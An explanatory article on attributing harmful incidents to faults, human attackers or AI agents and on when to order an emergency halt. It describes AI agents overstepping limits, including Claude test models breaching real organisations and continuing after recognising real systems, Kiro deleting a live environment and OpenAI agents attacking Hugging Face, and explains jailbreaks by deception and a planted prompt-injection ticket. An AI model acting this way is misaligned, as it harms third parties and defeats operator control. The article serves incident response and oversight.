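# Was it an autonomous AI, a human attacker or an ordinary fault? Attributing harmful incidents in time for an emergency halt

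## What investigators have to decide, and how soon

Incident attribution means judging what or who caused a harmful event, and how confident to be in that judgment. For most of the history of computing, the possible causes were a broken system or a person attacking it. AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision have added two more. They have also added the decision whether to order an emergency halt, which may depend on the attribution. An emergency halt means stopping AI systems that are running, on any scale from one job on one company's servers to many companies at once.

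In a hypothetical case, a cloud storage service used by several hospitals starts returning errors shortly after two in the morning. An hour later, the cloud company's engineers notice that someone or something is using a maintenance account's password and digital keys to open databases that the account has never opened before. One customer runs AI systems on the same machines. At four o'clock, an official from the national cyber agency calls to ask whether to switch off those systems, or every system like them. Nobody on the call can tell yet whether the errors and the unusual database access are related.

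American officials had to answer a milder version of that question in public in November 2026. Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide the next day, and by Tuesday Apple, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA) had also had failures. On Wednesday, six days after the first failure, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that "based on what we know today" these were separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes, according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% confident that no adversary was behind them, according to The Straits Times' *'Malicious' activity not behind US tech outages, say security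 officials*. The FAA had described a flood of data from routers in Texas and Arkansas but had still not announced an underlying cause, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

### Four explanations

At the same hearing, Representative Dan Goldman pressed Clayton about the NSA outage, asking, "It's either external or internal, right?", according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. Those two categories are too coarse when an AI agent might be the cause, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

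An AI model produces text or other output in reply to a request. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a store of passwords, so that it can take many actions in pursuit of a task and choose each one based on the last result. When an agent works through an account with the model provider, the company that runs the model, the provider can keep the prompts, the outputs and a list of the tools the agent called. For an open-weight model, such records may not exist anywhere, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. The victim holds the remaining evidence, much of it in logs, which are timestamped records of events on a computer, such as which account logged in, which file a program opened and which address a message came from.

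The incident at the cloud company has four possible explanations. The first is an ordinary fault, meaning a software bug, hardware failure, configuration error or human slip, with no attacker and no AI agent pursuing a goal. For example, a botched update could have broken the storage service and also sent a legitimate maintenance program into the wrong databases. The second is a human attacker without AI, who stole the credentials and is working through the databases by hand or with ordinary scripts. The third is human-directed AI use, in which the thief has given the credentials to an agent and named a target. This category applies however much of the work the agent does. The fourth is autonomous AI action, in which an agent causes harm that no person instructed or intended, even if a person set the original task. The customer's agent might have been told to finish a data transfer, found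 the maintenance key in a configuration file, and used it because the transfer would not go through otherwise.

Goldman's two categories do not cover that last explanation. AND Magazine's *Part 2* recounts how, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform widely used in the AI industry, from inside OpenAI's test environment, without any person telling them to. The attack was external for Hugging Face and internal for OpenAI.

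Saying that AI was involved does not in itself explain an incident. Mother Jones found that the NSA failure was the only one of the November outages with an explicit public link to AI, and the link was indirect. Clayton said the agency was patching a flaw that researchers had discovered with heavy AI assistance. The patching counts as maintenance, and switching off every AI agent in the country would not have brought the network back. The episode also suggests how a cluster of failures could arise without an attacker. Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University, told Fox 5 Atlanta (*FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*) that so many large organisations were very unlikely to have the same trouble with patches in one week unless something connected them. He may be right, but a wave of newly discovered flaws would connect the failures by forcing everyone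 to patch in a hurry. Senator Mark Warner offered roughly that account.

More than one explanation can also be true. A bug may cause a storage failure on the same night that a thief breaks in, and an investigator who assumes both events have the same cause will be wrong about at least one of them.

### From the machine to the intention

"Who did it?" is several questions. In the standard treatment, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Hoover Institution, 2016), the security scholar Herbert Lin separates attribution to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. His made-up example is an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas belonging to an 84-year-old woman named Karen. Somebody has taken over her machine through another one in Greece, where a man named George is at the keyboard.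 George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a senior Russian intelligence officer.

Attribution needs more levels when an incident may involve AI. Investigators have to ask which machine the harmful actions came from, which software or model was running on it, which account that software was using, which person or organisation was behind the account, and who, if anyone, intended the harm.

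Each answer usually takes longer than the one before because it needs evidence from further away. The victim's own logs may give the address of the nearest machine within minutes. To find out what was running on that machine, investigators need access to it, and in Lin's example it belongs to somebody else. Tying an address to a subscriber takes a subpoena to the internet company, which may have kept the relevant logs only briefly. If the next machine is abroad, investigators may need help from a foreign police force, which can refuse. Even tracing the activity to an account doesn't establish who used it, since credentials can be stolen. Lin compares this to knowing whose car killed a pedestrian without knowing who was driving. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2010 that identifying an attacker might take months, if it could be done at all. Lin's essay describes real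 improvement since then, but he still holds that early judgements are generally less believable than later ones because they rest on less information.

The answers can arrive in a different order. A provider that recognises its own agent in the victim's traffic could look up the account and read the instructions the same afternoon. Without that luck, an official who wants to know whether an AI "acted on its own" before deciding anything will be waiting for the answer that usually arrives last. Human-directed use and autonomous action may look identical to the victim, with the same model issuing the same commands at the same speed. The difference is whether somebody gave an instruction, on a system the victim cannot see.

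Finding the cause of an incident is separate from assigning blame. Lin distinguishes "who did it?" from "who is to blame?" using the example of a navy vessel that fires on another country's ship. Convention holds the state responsible for its armed forces, and its government has to show that the captain went rogue. Cyber incidents have no settled convention of that kind, and Lin says no amount of technical evidence will supply one. In the hospital case, even if the engineers establish that the customer's agent used the maintenance key, one could blame the customer for giving the agent too much freedom, the cloud company for leaving the key where a program could read it, or the provider for how it trained the model. Legal responsibility is another question, which depends on contracts, statutes and courts, and the answer may not match anyone's view of who was at fault. The engineers can cut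 off the agent's access before anyone has settled blame or legal responsibility.

### Two ways to be wrong

An official deciding whether to order an emergency halt can err by ordering one when the cause was an ordinary fault, or by waiting for better evidence while an AI agent continues to cause harm.

A mistaken halt stops the AI systems' useful work without repairing the storage service, and it could even slow the repair. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* argues that defenders increasingly depend on AI tools to find flaws before attackers do. A broad halt would take those tools away from the people trying to work out what happened. Cato is an advocacy organisation that opposes heavy regulation of AI, so it has an interest in this point, but the point holds regardless of its politics. The piece also cites reports that automated social media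 accounts spread the theory that AI had caused the November outages, so public pressure for a halt is poor evidence that one is needed.

How long investigators can safely wait depends on how fast the intruder moves. On 13 November, the day of the ground stop, the FBI warned companies about ARTEX, an openly available AI program that attacks networks. Some intrusions with it had gone "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours" (privileged access means an administrator's powers over a system), according to the alert as quoted by Shalev (2026) in *America Is Under Cyberattack by New Autonomous Agent Hackers*. The newsletter's headline claim was that such hackers were behind the outages, which officials denied the next day. The six days between the first outage and Clayton's testimony look very long compared with three hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since officials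 surely had working answers before they gave public ones, and the ARTEX intrusions in the alert had people behind them. Still, there is no obvious reason why an agent acting without instructions would be slower.

How long an investigator can reasonably wait depends partly on how fast the harm grows. An intruder who takes over ten accounts an hour has sixty after six hours, and another hour spent reading logs adds ten more. If the intruder instead starts with ten accounts and the number doubles every hour, the total after six hours is 640, with 480 of those taken in the last two hours. Another hour of reading logs then adds 640 more.

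How long investigators can wait also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. Engineers can restart a storage service, but they cannot recall patient records that an intruder has copied and published. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has proposed five severity levels for loss of control over AI. IST's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. It also notes that early signs in working systems often pass for "glitches". Waiting too long therefore tends to look like sensible fault-finding to the people doing it. Waiting does little damage when the event is what *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls a "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience but is neither severe nor persistent enough to reach the economic threshold for a national-level event in the United States.

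In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) combine these two considerations with a third. They argue that authorities should escalate before anyone has confirmed harm when the window for intervention is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger developing and the damage it does. The hospital case plausibly meets the last condition from the first minute, because the cloud company sees the databases and the model provider, if there is one, sees the agent.

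### The missing threshold

A threshold agreed in advance would spare the official some of this reasoning during an incident. The research organisation RAND studied how ready governments were for loss of control, which it defined as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Its report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found "no clear thresholds" for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments also lacked a common framework for analysing the risk, and detection relied on the developers' own tests and monitoring. The gap remained the following spring, when Gruetzemacher (2026) observed that very little work addressed what to do once an AI system was operating outside human control.

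*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises in which groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played a cabinet while criminals used a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. Because the players had no agreed threshold to trigger a response, they spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to take the developer's word for how dangerous its model was.

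In an earlier American exercise on attribution, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025, *Infinite Potential*) ran the same scenario four times with serving and former officials and policy analysts. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. One week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it. In the first round, the players preferred incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt its next move, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. The designers chose the week's delay, so it is not evidence of how long attribution would really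 take, but the incompatible responses came from the players.

A written threshold still requires attribution if it depends on the cause. Gomez and colleagues built an escalation framework for deciding when an incident calls for international coordination, and tested it on ten incidents. Its first gate is whether AI was a causal factor, and incidents that fail it are excluded. The framework has an emergency lane that escalates a developer's loss of control over a model before anyone has confirmed harm, but an incident must pass the first gate to reach it. At four in the morning, investigators in the hospital case have a storage fault and a misused key but nothing yet to connect them, so the case has not reached the emergency lane.

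## What counts as an AI acting on its own

Suppose the engineers in the hospital case learn by five o'clock that an AI agent used the maintenance key. The official from the cyber agency will probably ask next whether the agent did it on its own. That question can have more than one meaning, because people may call an agent "autonomous" if it chose its own commands after a person picked the victim, or if it went after a victim that nobody had picked. Headlines often treat the question as a yes-or-no one. For example, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) applies the word to an agent that tried to get cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company.

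Whether an AI acted on its own is easier to judge by asking six narrower questions. Who set the goal? Who chose the target? Who chose the means, such as which flaw to exploit or which key to use? Who knew that harm was happening? Who could have stopped it? Who removed the safeguards that should have prevented it? In most incidents, the answer is a person for some of these questions and an AI agent, or nobody, for others.

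### How much of the work the AI did

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, got into a handful of them.

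The group had built software that split an attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a security firm. A person entered a target, and Claude worked through the jobs until it reached a decision reserved for the operators: whether to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into the network, or which data to take. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

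Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post, Anthropic put the human part at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign. Both figures may be right, since the human share depends on what one counts. Measured by time, the person in that example worked about 3 or 4% as long as Claude did. Measured by difficulty, the human share is larger. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the software was the hardest part, and that people did it. If one counts only the decisions to escalate, people made all of them.

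Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report described off-the-shelf techniques and contained no indicators of compromise (the addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders recognise an attack). Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often humans had to intervene. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it "a marketing stunt". According to The Stack, the AI scientist Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also had to correct its post the next day, because it had written "thousands of requests per second"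 instead of thousands of requests, often several per second.

Easterly's point holds up best. The 80 to 90% figure is one company's estimate, based on the pace and volume of requests in records that outsiders cannot inspect. Claude also invented credentials and overstated what it had found, so the operators had to check its results. But these objections concern only how much of the work Claude did. Klein himself said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and nobody on either side claimed that Claude had picked the targets. GTG-1002 was human-directed AI use, and would have been even if Claude had done 99% of the work.

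Later attackers have done even less themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes Operation Snowball, which the security firm Malbear Labs reported in November 2026 after finding the attacker's working folder open on the internet. The operator gave an agent a range of network addresses, put three machines off-limits, and otherwise sent short messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". When security software blocked one exploit, the agent changed its approach without direction from the operator. The same month, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported on a system called exploit_agent, which compared software before and after a security update to work out what the update had fixed, wrote code to exploit the flaw, and could run that code automatically. According to *Google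 flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* (Kumari), the system still had an operator, who appeared interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, grades attacks by how much of the work the AI did. It lists 289 reported attacks since 2023: 25 that the AI ran on its own, 67 that were semi-autonomous and 197 in which it assisted a human. The database is meant to track attacks "where attackers used AI", so a person who wanted the harm may still have ordered an attack that the AI ran on its own.

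### Harm that the user did not want

In other incidents the person who started the agent wanted something harmless. In December 2025 a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending stopped working for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the source of this account, adds that the agent had the same permissions as its operator and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

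Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company also denied that a second incident in the newspaper's report had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon.

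The two accounts of the December incident differ less than they seem to, because neither side disputes that an agent was using a role with too many permissions. Amazon conceded that AI tools were involved when it called their involvement "a coincidence", and in its rebuttal it did not contest the detail about deleting the environment. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment, but neither side has published evidence on whether a person would have done so.

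The label then depends on whether an engineer read and approved Kiro's plan, which nobody has made public. If Kiro chose the deletion and went ahead without anyone reading the plan, the interruption was a small case of autonomous AI action, because no person had instructed the harm. If an engineer read the plan and approved it, a human slip is the better description. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized" and the event a malfunction, although the newspaper's sources had said that engineers allowed the changes. A company's own account can also change. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 an internal Amazon document, prepared for a meeting, first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a different set of outages, and that someone deleted the reference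 before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that the cause was unrelated to AI.

Test agents have done more serious harm while carrying out assigned tasks. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the third-party test environments were misconfigured.

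The models behaved differently from one another once they reached real systems. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available. The earliest case dated from April, and Anthropic found it in July. Anthropic could have stopped any of these runs if it had known about them.

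### Instructions from a stranger

Prompt injection makes the line even harder to draw. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish which text it should follow. An attacker can therefore try to misuse another person's agent by putting an instruction in a web page, email or shared file that the agent may later read.

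In the hospital case, suppose the customer asks its agent to finish a data transfer and to check the support tickets for known problems. A stranger has filed a ticket with instructions for any automated assistant to fetch the maintenance key and copy the patient database to an outside address. The agent follows them. The victim's logs show the customer's agent opening the databases, and the provider's records show an ordinary request from an ordinary customer. An investigator who checks only these records will conclude that the agent acted on its own, although a person planned the theft. The evidence of that is in the ticket, among the other material the agent read during the task.

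Under the definitions used here, this is human-directed AI use, but the person who directed it is not the account holder and may never have had an account with the provider. That person may not have chosen the victim, since the same text on a public web page would work on whichever agent read it. The case would not be human-directed use if the ticket were an old note from a careless engineer ("if the transfer fails, use the maintenance key"), because nobody would have wanted any harm, even though the agent followed a third party's instruction. To tell the two cases apart, investigators need to find out who wrote the text and why.

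The table grades five cases on the six questions. The Kiro column follows the newspaper's sources where Amazon has not contradicted them. The planted-instruction column covers the hypothetical ticket.

| Question | GTG-1002 | Operation Snowball | Planted instruction | Kiro interruption | Claude test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Person: the operators | Person: the operator | Person: a stranger set the harmful goal, the customer a harmless one | Person: engineers wanted a routine change | Person: testers wanted a practice break-in |
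| Who chose the target? | Person | Shared: operator set the address range, agent worked within it | Person: the stranger | Agent, unless an engineer approved the plan | Nobody on purpose |
| Who chose the means? | Mostly agent, with human approval to escalate | Agent | Shared: the ticket named the key, the agent worked out the steps | Agent, unless an engineer approved the plan | Agent |
| Who knew of the harm? | The operators | The operator | The stranger | Apparently nobody beforehand | Nobody at Anthropic until July |
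| Who could have stopped it? | The operators and Anthropic | The operator | The customer, the cloud company and the provider | The engineers | Anthropic |
| Who removed the safeguards? | The operators, by deceiving the model | The operator, with a very long prompt against refusals | The stranger, by going around them | Amazon, by leaving the role too broad | Anthropic and its test supplier |

The last cell needs explanation. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, which implies the test runs lacked them. The supplier's misconfiguration then left a route to the internet.

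### Loss of control

Official definitions of the worst cases depend on whether anyone controls the AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Gruetzemacher quotes it, defines loss of control as a scenario in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". None of the five cases meets this definition. In GTG-1002 and Operation Snowball, someone was in control throughout, though not someone who should have been. The customer could have shut off the agent that read the ticket. Anthropic regained control of its test agents by suspending the tests. An official who waits for "loss of control" in this sense before acting will therefore fail to stop many harmful agents.

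Gruetzemacher uses this definition to sort incidents, first by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. No response plan will help in the impossible cases, so he recommends spending on prevention. He then divides the costly cases by intent. In adversarial incidents an AI deliberately undermines human control, while accidental incidents come from the way systems interact or from people depending on them too much. He also defines three classes by severity. In Class 0 the response stays within a single data centre. In Class 1 authorities shut down computing clusters or parts of the network. In Class 2 they shut down critical infrastructure such as power, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

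In this scheme, intent decides the kind of halt. Accidental incidents get circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, on the theory that disconnecting the systems from each other ends the trouble. Adversarial incidents get measures that stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because an adversary will adapt. The reasoning is sound, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so it applies only after someone has worked out which kind of incident it is. He also describes accidental incidents that look adversarial from the outside. A further difficulty is that the agent in Operation Snowball adapted when defenders blocked it, as his adversary would, even though it was taking orders from a person. For someone choosing between a quick reset and a lasting block, it is probably better to ask whether the intruder is working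 around the defences, which the victim can observe, than whether an AI intends to escape control.

### Which answers change the response

The distinction is useful because several of the six answers would lead the official to call a different person or switch off a different thing. The label itself is open to doubt, since every case in the table involves a person at some earlier stage and an agent choosing at least some of its own steps, and the company with the most to lose often gets to pick the label.

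The goal determines whether stopping the agent ends the incident. If an outsider wants the harm, that person can switch to another tool once the agent is stopped. Anthropic spent ten days mapping GTG-1002's operation and banning its accounts as it found them, while coordinating with the authorities. Bans have limits against a system like exploit_agent, which could also use models running on local machines, where no provider can block access. Responders then have to shut the attacker out of the victims' networks and try to find them. If nobody wants the harm, ending the task may be enough. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and nobody outside the company had a reason to restart them.

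If the agent was following an instruction planted in a ticket, the cloud company should cut off the customer's agent to stop the copying. But banning the customer from the provider's service would punish a victim and leave the ticket in place for the next agent that reads it. The official needs to call whoever runs the ticket system.

Responders who know who chose the target can work out whom else to warn. For GTG-1002, that meant the other organisations the operators had broken into. The test incidents had no list of intended victims, so Anthropic had to search for other runs with the same fault, and it found that four of the six runs had hit the same organisation (company post, quoted in Willison 2026). The state of the model's safeguards affects how wide a halt should be. If a model did harm only in a test setting without its usual protections, there is reason to stop the tests and leave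 the public service running. If an ordinary customer got around the protections with a prompt, other customers can probably do the same.

The most useful of the six questions during the first hours is who can stop it, and the answer does not depend on anyone's intentions. The cloud company can disable the maintenance key at four in the morning, whoever or whatever is using it.

Whether anyone knew what the agent would do matters mainly for assigning blame. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from an American law firm, considers three scenarios under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. A user who tells an agent to hack is in much the same legal position as someone who hacks with ordinary software. A user who gives a capable agent vague instructions may be liable if the break-in was foreseeable, particularly if the user deliberately avoided finding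 out how the agent got its results. If neither the developer nor the operator anticipated what the agent did, prosecutors will struggle to prove the knowledge or intent that the law generally requires. No court has yet decided a criminal case of this kind. In civil cases, a recent California law generally prevents defendants from escaping liability solely because an AI acted autonomously.

The AI's share of the work matters even less. A high share may mean a fast attack, but responders can measure the speed directly. Knowing whether Kiro or its user was at fault would not have changed the repair much either. After the December incident, Amazon began requiring a second engineer to review changes to live systems. The Decoder thought this was hard to square with the claim of user error, but the review seems a reasonable precaution, since a second engineer could catch a bad plan whether it came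 from a colleague or from Kiro.

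## Ruling out an ordinary fault

Before anyone can ask what an AI agent was trying to do, engineers have to find out whether an agent or an attacker was involved at all. Finding an ordinary fault is usually better evidence that neither was involved than searching for an intruder and finding none. If undoing one change makes a failure stop, there is much less reason to suspect an intruder. When a search finds no intruder, the engineers may have searched in the wrong place.

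### The first checks

Engineers normally start by listing everything that they, their suppliers and their automated tools changed in the hours before the failure, such as software, configuration files and permissions. In the hospital case, suppose an update reached the storage service at ten to two, shortly before the errors began. The update may be the cause, but the timing is weaker evidence than it looks because large systems change constantly. If a company makes two changes an hour on average, at random times, about 86% of failures will follow some change within an hour even if no change ever caused one. The list should also record who or what made each change, because tracing the failure to a change does not rule out AI if an agent made that change, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon.

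The next step is to check what the failed machines have in common. If every failed server runs the new version of the storage software and the servers on the old version are fine, the new version is probably at fault. If servers on both versions fail, but only when their traffic passes through one data centre, the network is a more likely cause. Neither pattern rules out an attacker. Someone exploiting a flaw can hit only the versions that contain it, and someone who has tampered with an update will hit exactly the machines that installed it.

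Rolling back the change is the closest engineers can get to an experiment. They restore the old version on some servers and leave the others alone. If only the restored servers recover, the failure depended on the change, though the engineers still don't know why the change did harm or whether somebody meant it to. If no servers recover, the change may still be the cause, because a crashed machine or a damaged database can stay broken after the change is reversed. The engineers should copy the logs before they start, since reinstalling software can erase an intruder's traces.

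Suppose the rollback in the hospital case restores the storage service at half past four, but the maintenance account keeps opening databases. The update explains the errors but not the account's activity, so the engineers check for unfamiliar logins, new accounts and new permissions. An unfamiliar login shows that someone or something had the credentials, but not that the login broke anything. The quickest way to learn more is often to call the account's owner. A clean log is only weak evidence that there was no intruder, because an intruder with a valid password looks like the owner.

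When several organisations fail at the same time, investigators also need to know whether they share a supplier. A shared supplier can explain the failures without a coordinated attack on its customers, but an attack on the supplier would produce the same pattern. If the organisations share no supplier, the failures may still be a coincidence.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out hostile traffic. On 18 November 2025 much of that network began returning error pages. The detailed post-mortem Cloudflare (2025) published the same day shows capable engineers going through these checks under pressure and spending part of the time on the wrong explanation.

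The fault began in a product that estimates whether a visitor is a person or an automated program. It relies on a file of the traits, or "features", that a machine-learning model uses to judge each request. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it had room for 200. A database query rebuilt the file every few minutes. At 11:05 UTC Cloudflare changed the database's permissions so that users' queries could see some underlying tables that had previously been hidden. The query that rebuilt the file did not specify which set of tables it wanted, so it began to return duplicates. The file grew past 200 features, and the software that routes customers' traffic failed when it tried to load the file.

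The first errors reached customers at 11:28, according to the post-mortem's timeline, although its text puts the start at 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, engineers began investigating a minute later, and they opened an incident call at 11:35. They first saw slow responses from Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, which might have helped with an overload but could not repair a bad file.

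Some engineers suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target with requests, partly because the network kept recovering and then failing again. The permissions change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so each rebuild produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. Cloudflare described the recoveries as "very unusual behavior for an internal error". Its public status page then went down too. Cloudflare hosts that page outside its own network so that an internal failure cannot affect it, and some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both. In the incident chat, engineers worried that this was another in a recent series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices.

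The status page failure was a coincidence, but it misled people who were looking for a single cause of both failures. No fault inside Cloudflare could have brought the page down, so they had to look for someone outside the company.

However, *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that the failures appeared as "500" errors. A 500 error means the server received the request but failed to process it, so the network path was probably working. That makes a software fault more likely, though an overloaded server can also return errors.

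At 13:05 the engineers switched Workers KV and Cloudflare's login service to an earlier version of the traffic-routing software. The earlier version had the same weakness, but errors fell. The switch therefore reduced the harm half an hour before the team was confident, by 13:37, that the feature file had triggered the outage. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files and confirmed that service recovered with an old one. They sent the old file to the whole network, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. Logins to the customer dashboard slowed again from 14:40 to 15:30 because of a backlog of people trying to get in. An observer could have mistaken this slowdown for a second attack. All services were normal at 17:06.

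The test with the old file settled the matter, but a similar test in the first hour would have been harder to interpret, because the service was still sometimes recovering by itself. If half the database cluster had received the change, each rebuild would have had an even chance of producing a good file. Three good files in a row, or about a quarter of an hour of normal service, would then happen by luck one time in eight. Once every part of the cluster was producing bad files, the service stopped recovering by itself, so a recovery after a rollback was strong evidence that the rollback had caused it.

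Cloudflare took two hours and nine minutes from the first errors to reach a confident answer. That is fast, and Cloudflare owned both the broken software and the records needed to diagnose it. Even so, some ARTEX intruders gained an administrator's powers within three hours, according to the FBI's alert, and a diagnosis as long as Cloudflare's would take up most of that time.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

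On 19 July 2024 Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and many other organisations crashed and restarted repeatedly. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, under 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was concentrated in important places. Early reports blamed Microsoft, as Mobile World Live recounts. Users had been having trouble with Microsoft 365 since 11 p.m. British time the evening before, about six hours before the faulty update existed. This was another coincidence that made the real cause harder to see.

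The affected machines all ran Falcon, a security product made by CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) explains that the company released a new file of detection rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The only machines at risk were Windows machines that ran Falcon version 7.11 or later and were online during those 78 minutes. Mac and Linux machines did not use the file and kept working.

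The mistake was older than the update. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), version 7.11, released in February, contained a definition with 21 input fields and code that supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because every set of rules accepted any value in the 21st field. One of the new rules in July required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An engineer who examined only that day's changes would have found the rule that triggered the crash but missed the defect in version 7.11.

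Windows can save a record of its memory when it crashes, and these crash dumps showed that CrowdStrike's driver had failed. Customers had their own dumps and Microsoft published an analysis, so nobody had to rely entirely on CrowdStrike to learn which program was responsible. But the dumps could not prove that the failure was accidental, because a saboteur who had put a bad rule into the update might have left much the same record. To rule out sabotage, investigators needed CrowdStrike's internal account of where the rule came from and why it had passed the company's tests.

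CrowdStrike's denial of an attack was published within hours. Associated Press' *Cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike said an issue that has caused major disruptions* (2024) is timestamped 5:59 a.m., nearly six hours after the release if that is US Eastern time. The French cyber agency was more cautious and said only that it had no evidence of an attack, as DW's *Global cyber outage blamed on security software update* reports. That was sensible, because the agency could not see CrowdStrike's release records.

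### The Illinois water pump, 2011

In November 2011 a pump failed at the Curran-Gardner water district, a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the logs of the SCADA system, the computers that monitor and control the equipment, and found a June login from a Russian address. Two days later a state intelligence centre, staffed by state police and federal agencies, issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that an intruder in Russia had turned the control system on and off until the pump burned out.

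The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped to set up the system. *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* (Zetter, 2011) reports that the utility had phoned him in June to ask him to look at some data, not knowing he was on holiday in Russia. He logged in and looked at the data but changed nothing. His username was in the log beside the Russian IP address, but nobody at the intelligence centre called him. Whoever wrote the report assumed that a hacker had stolen his password.

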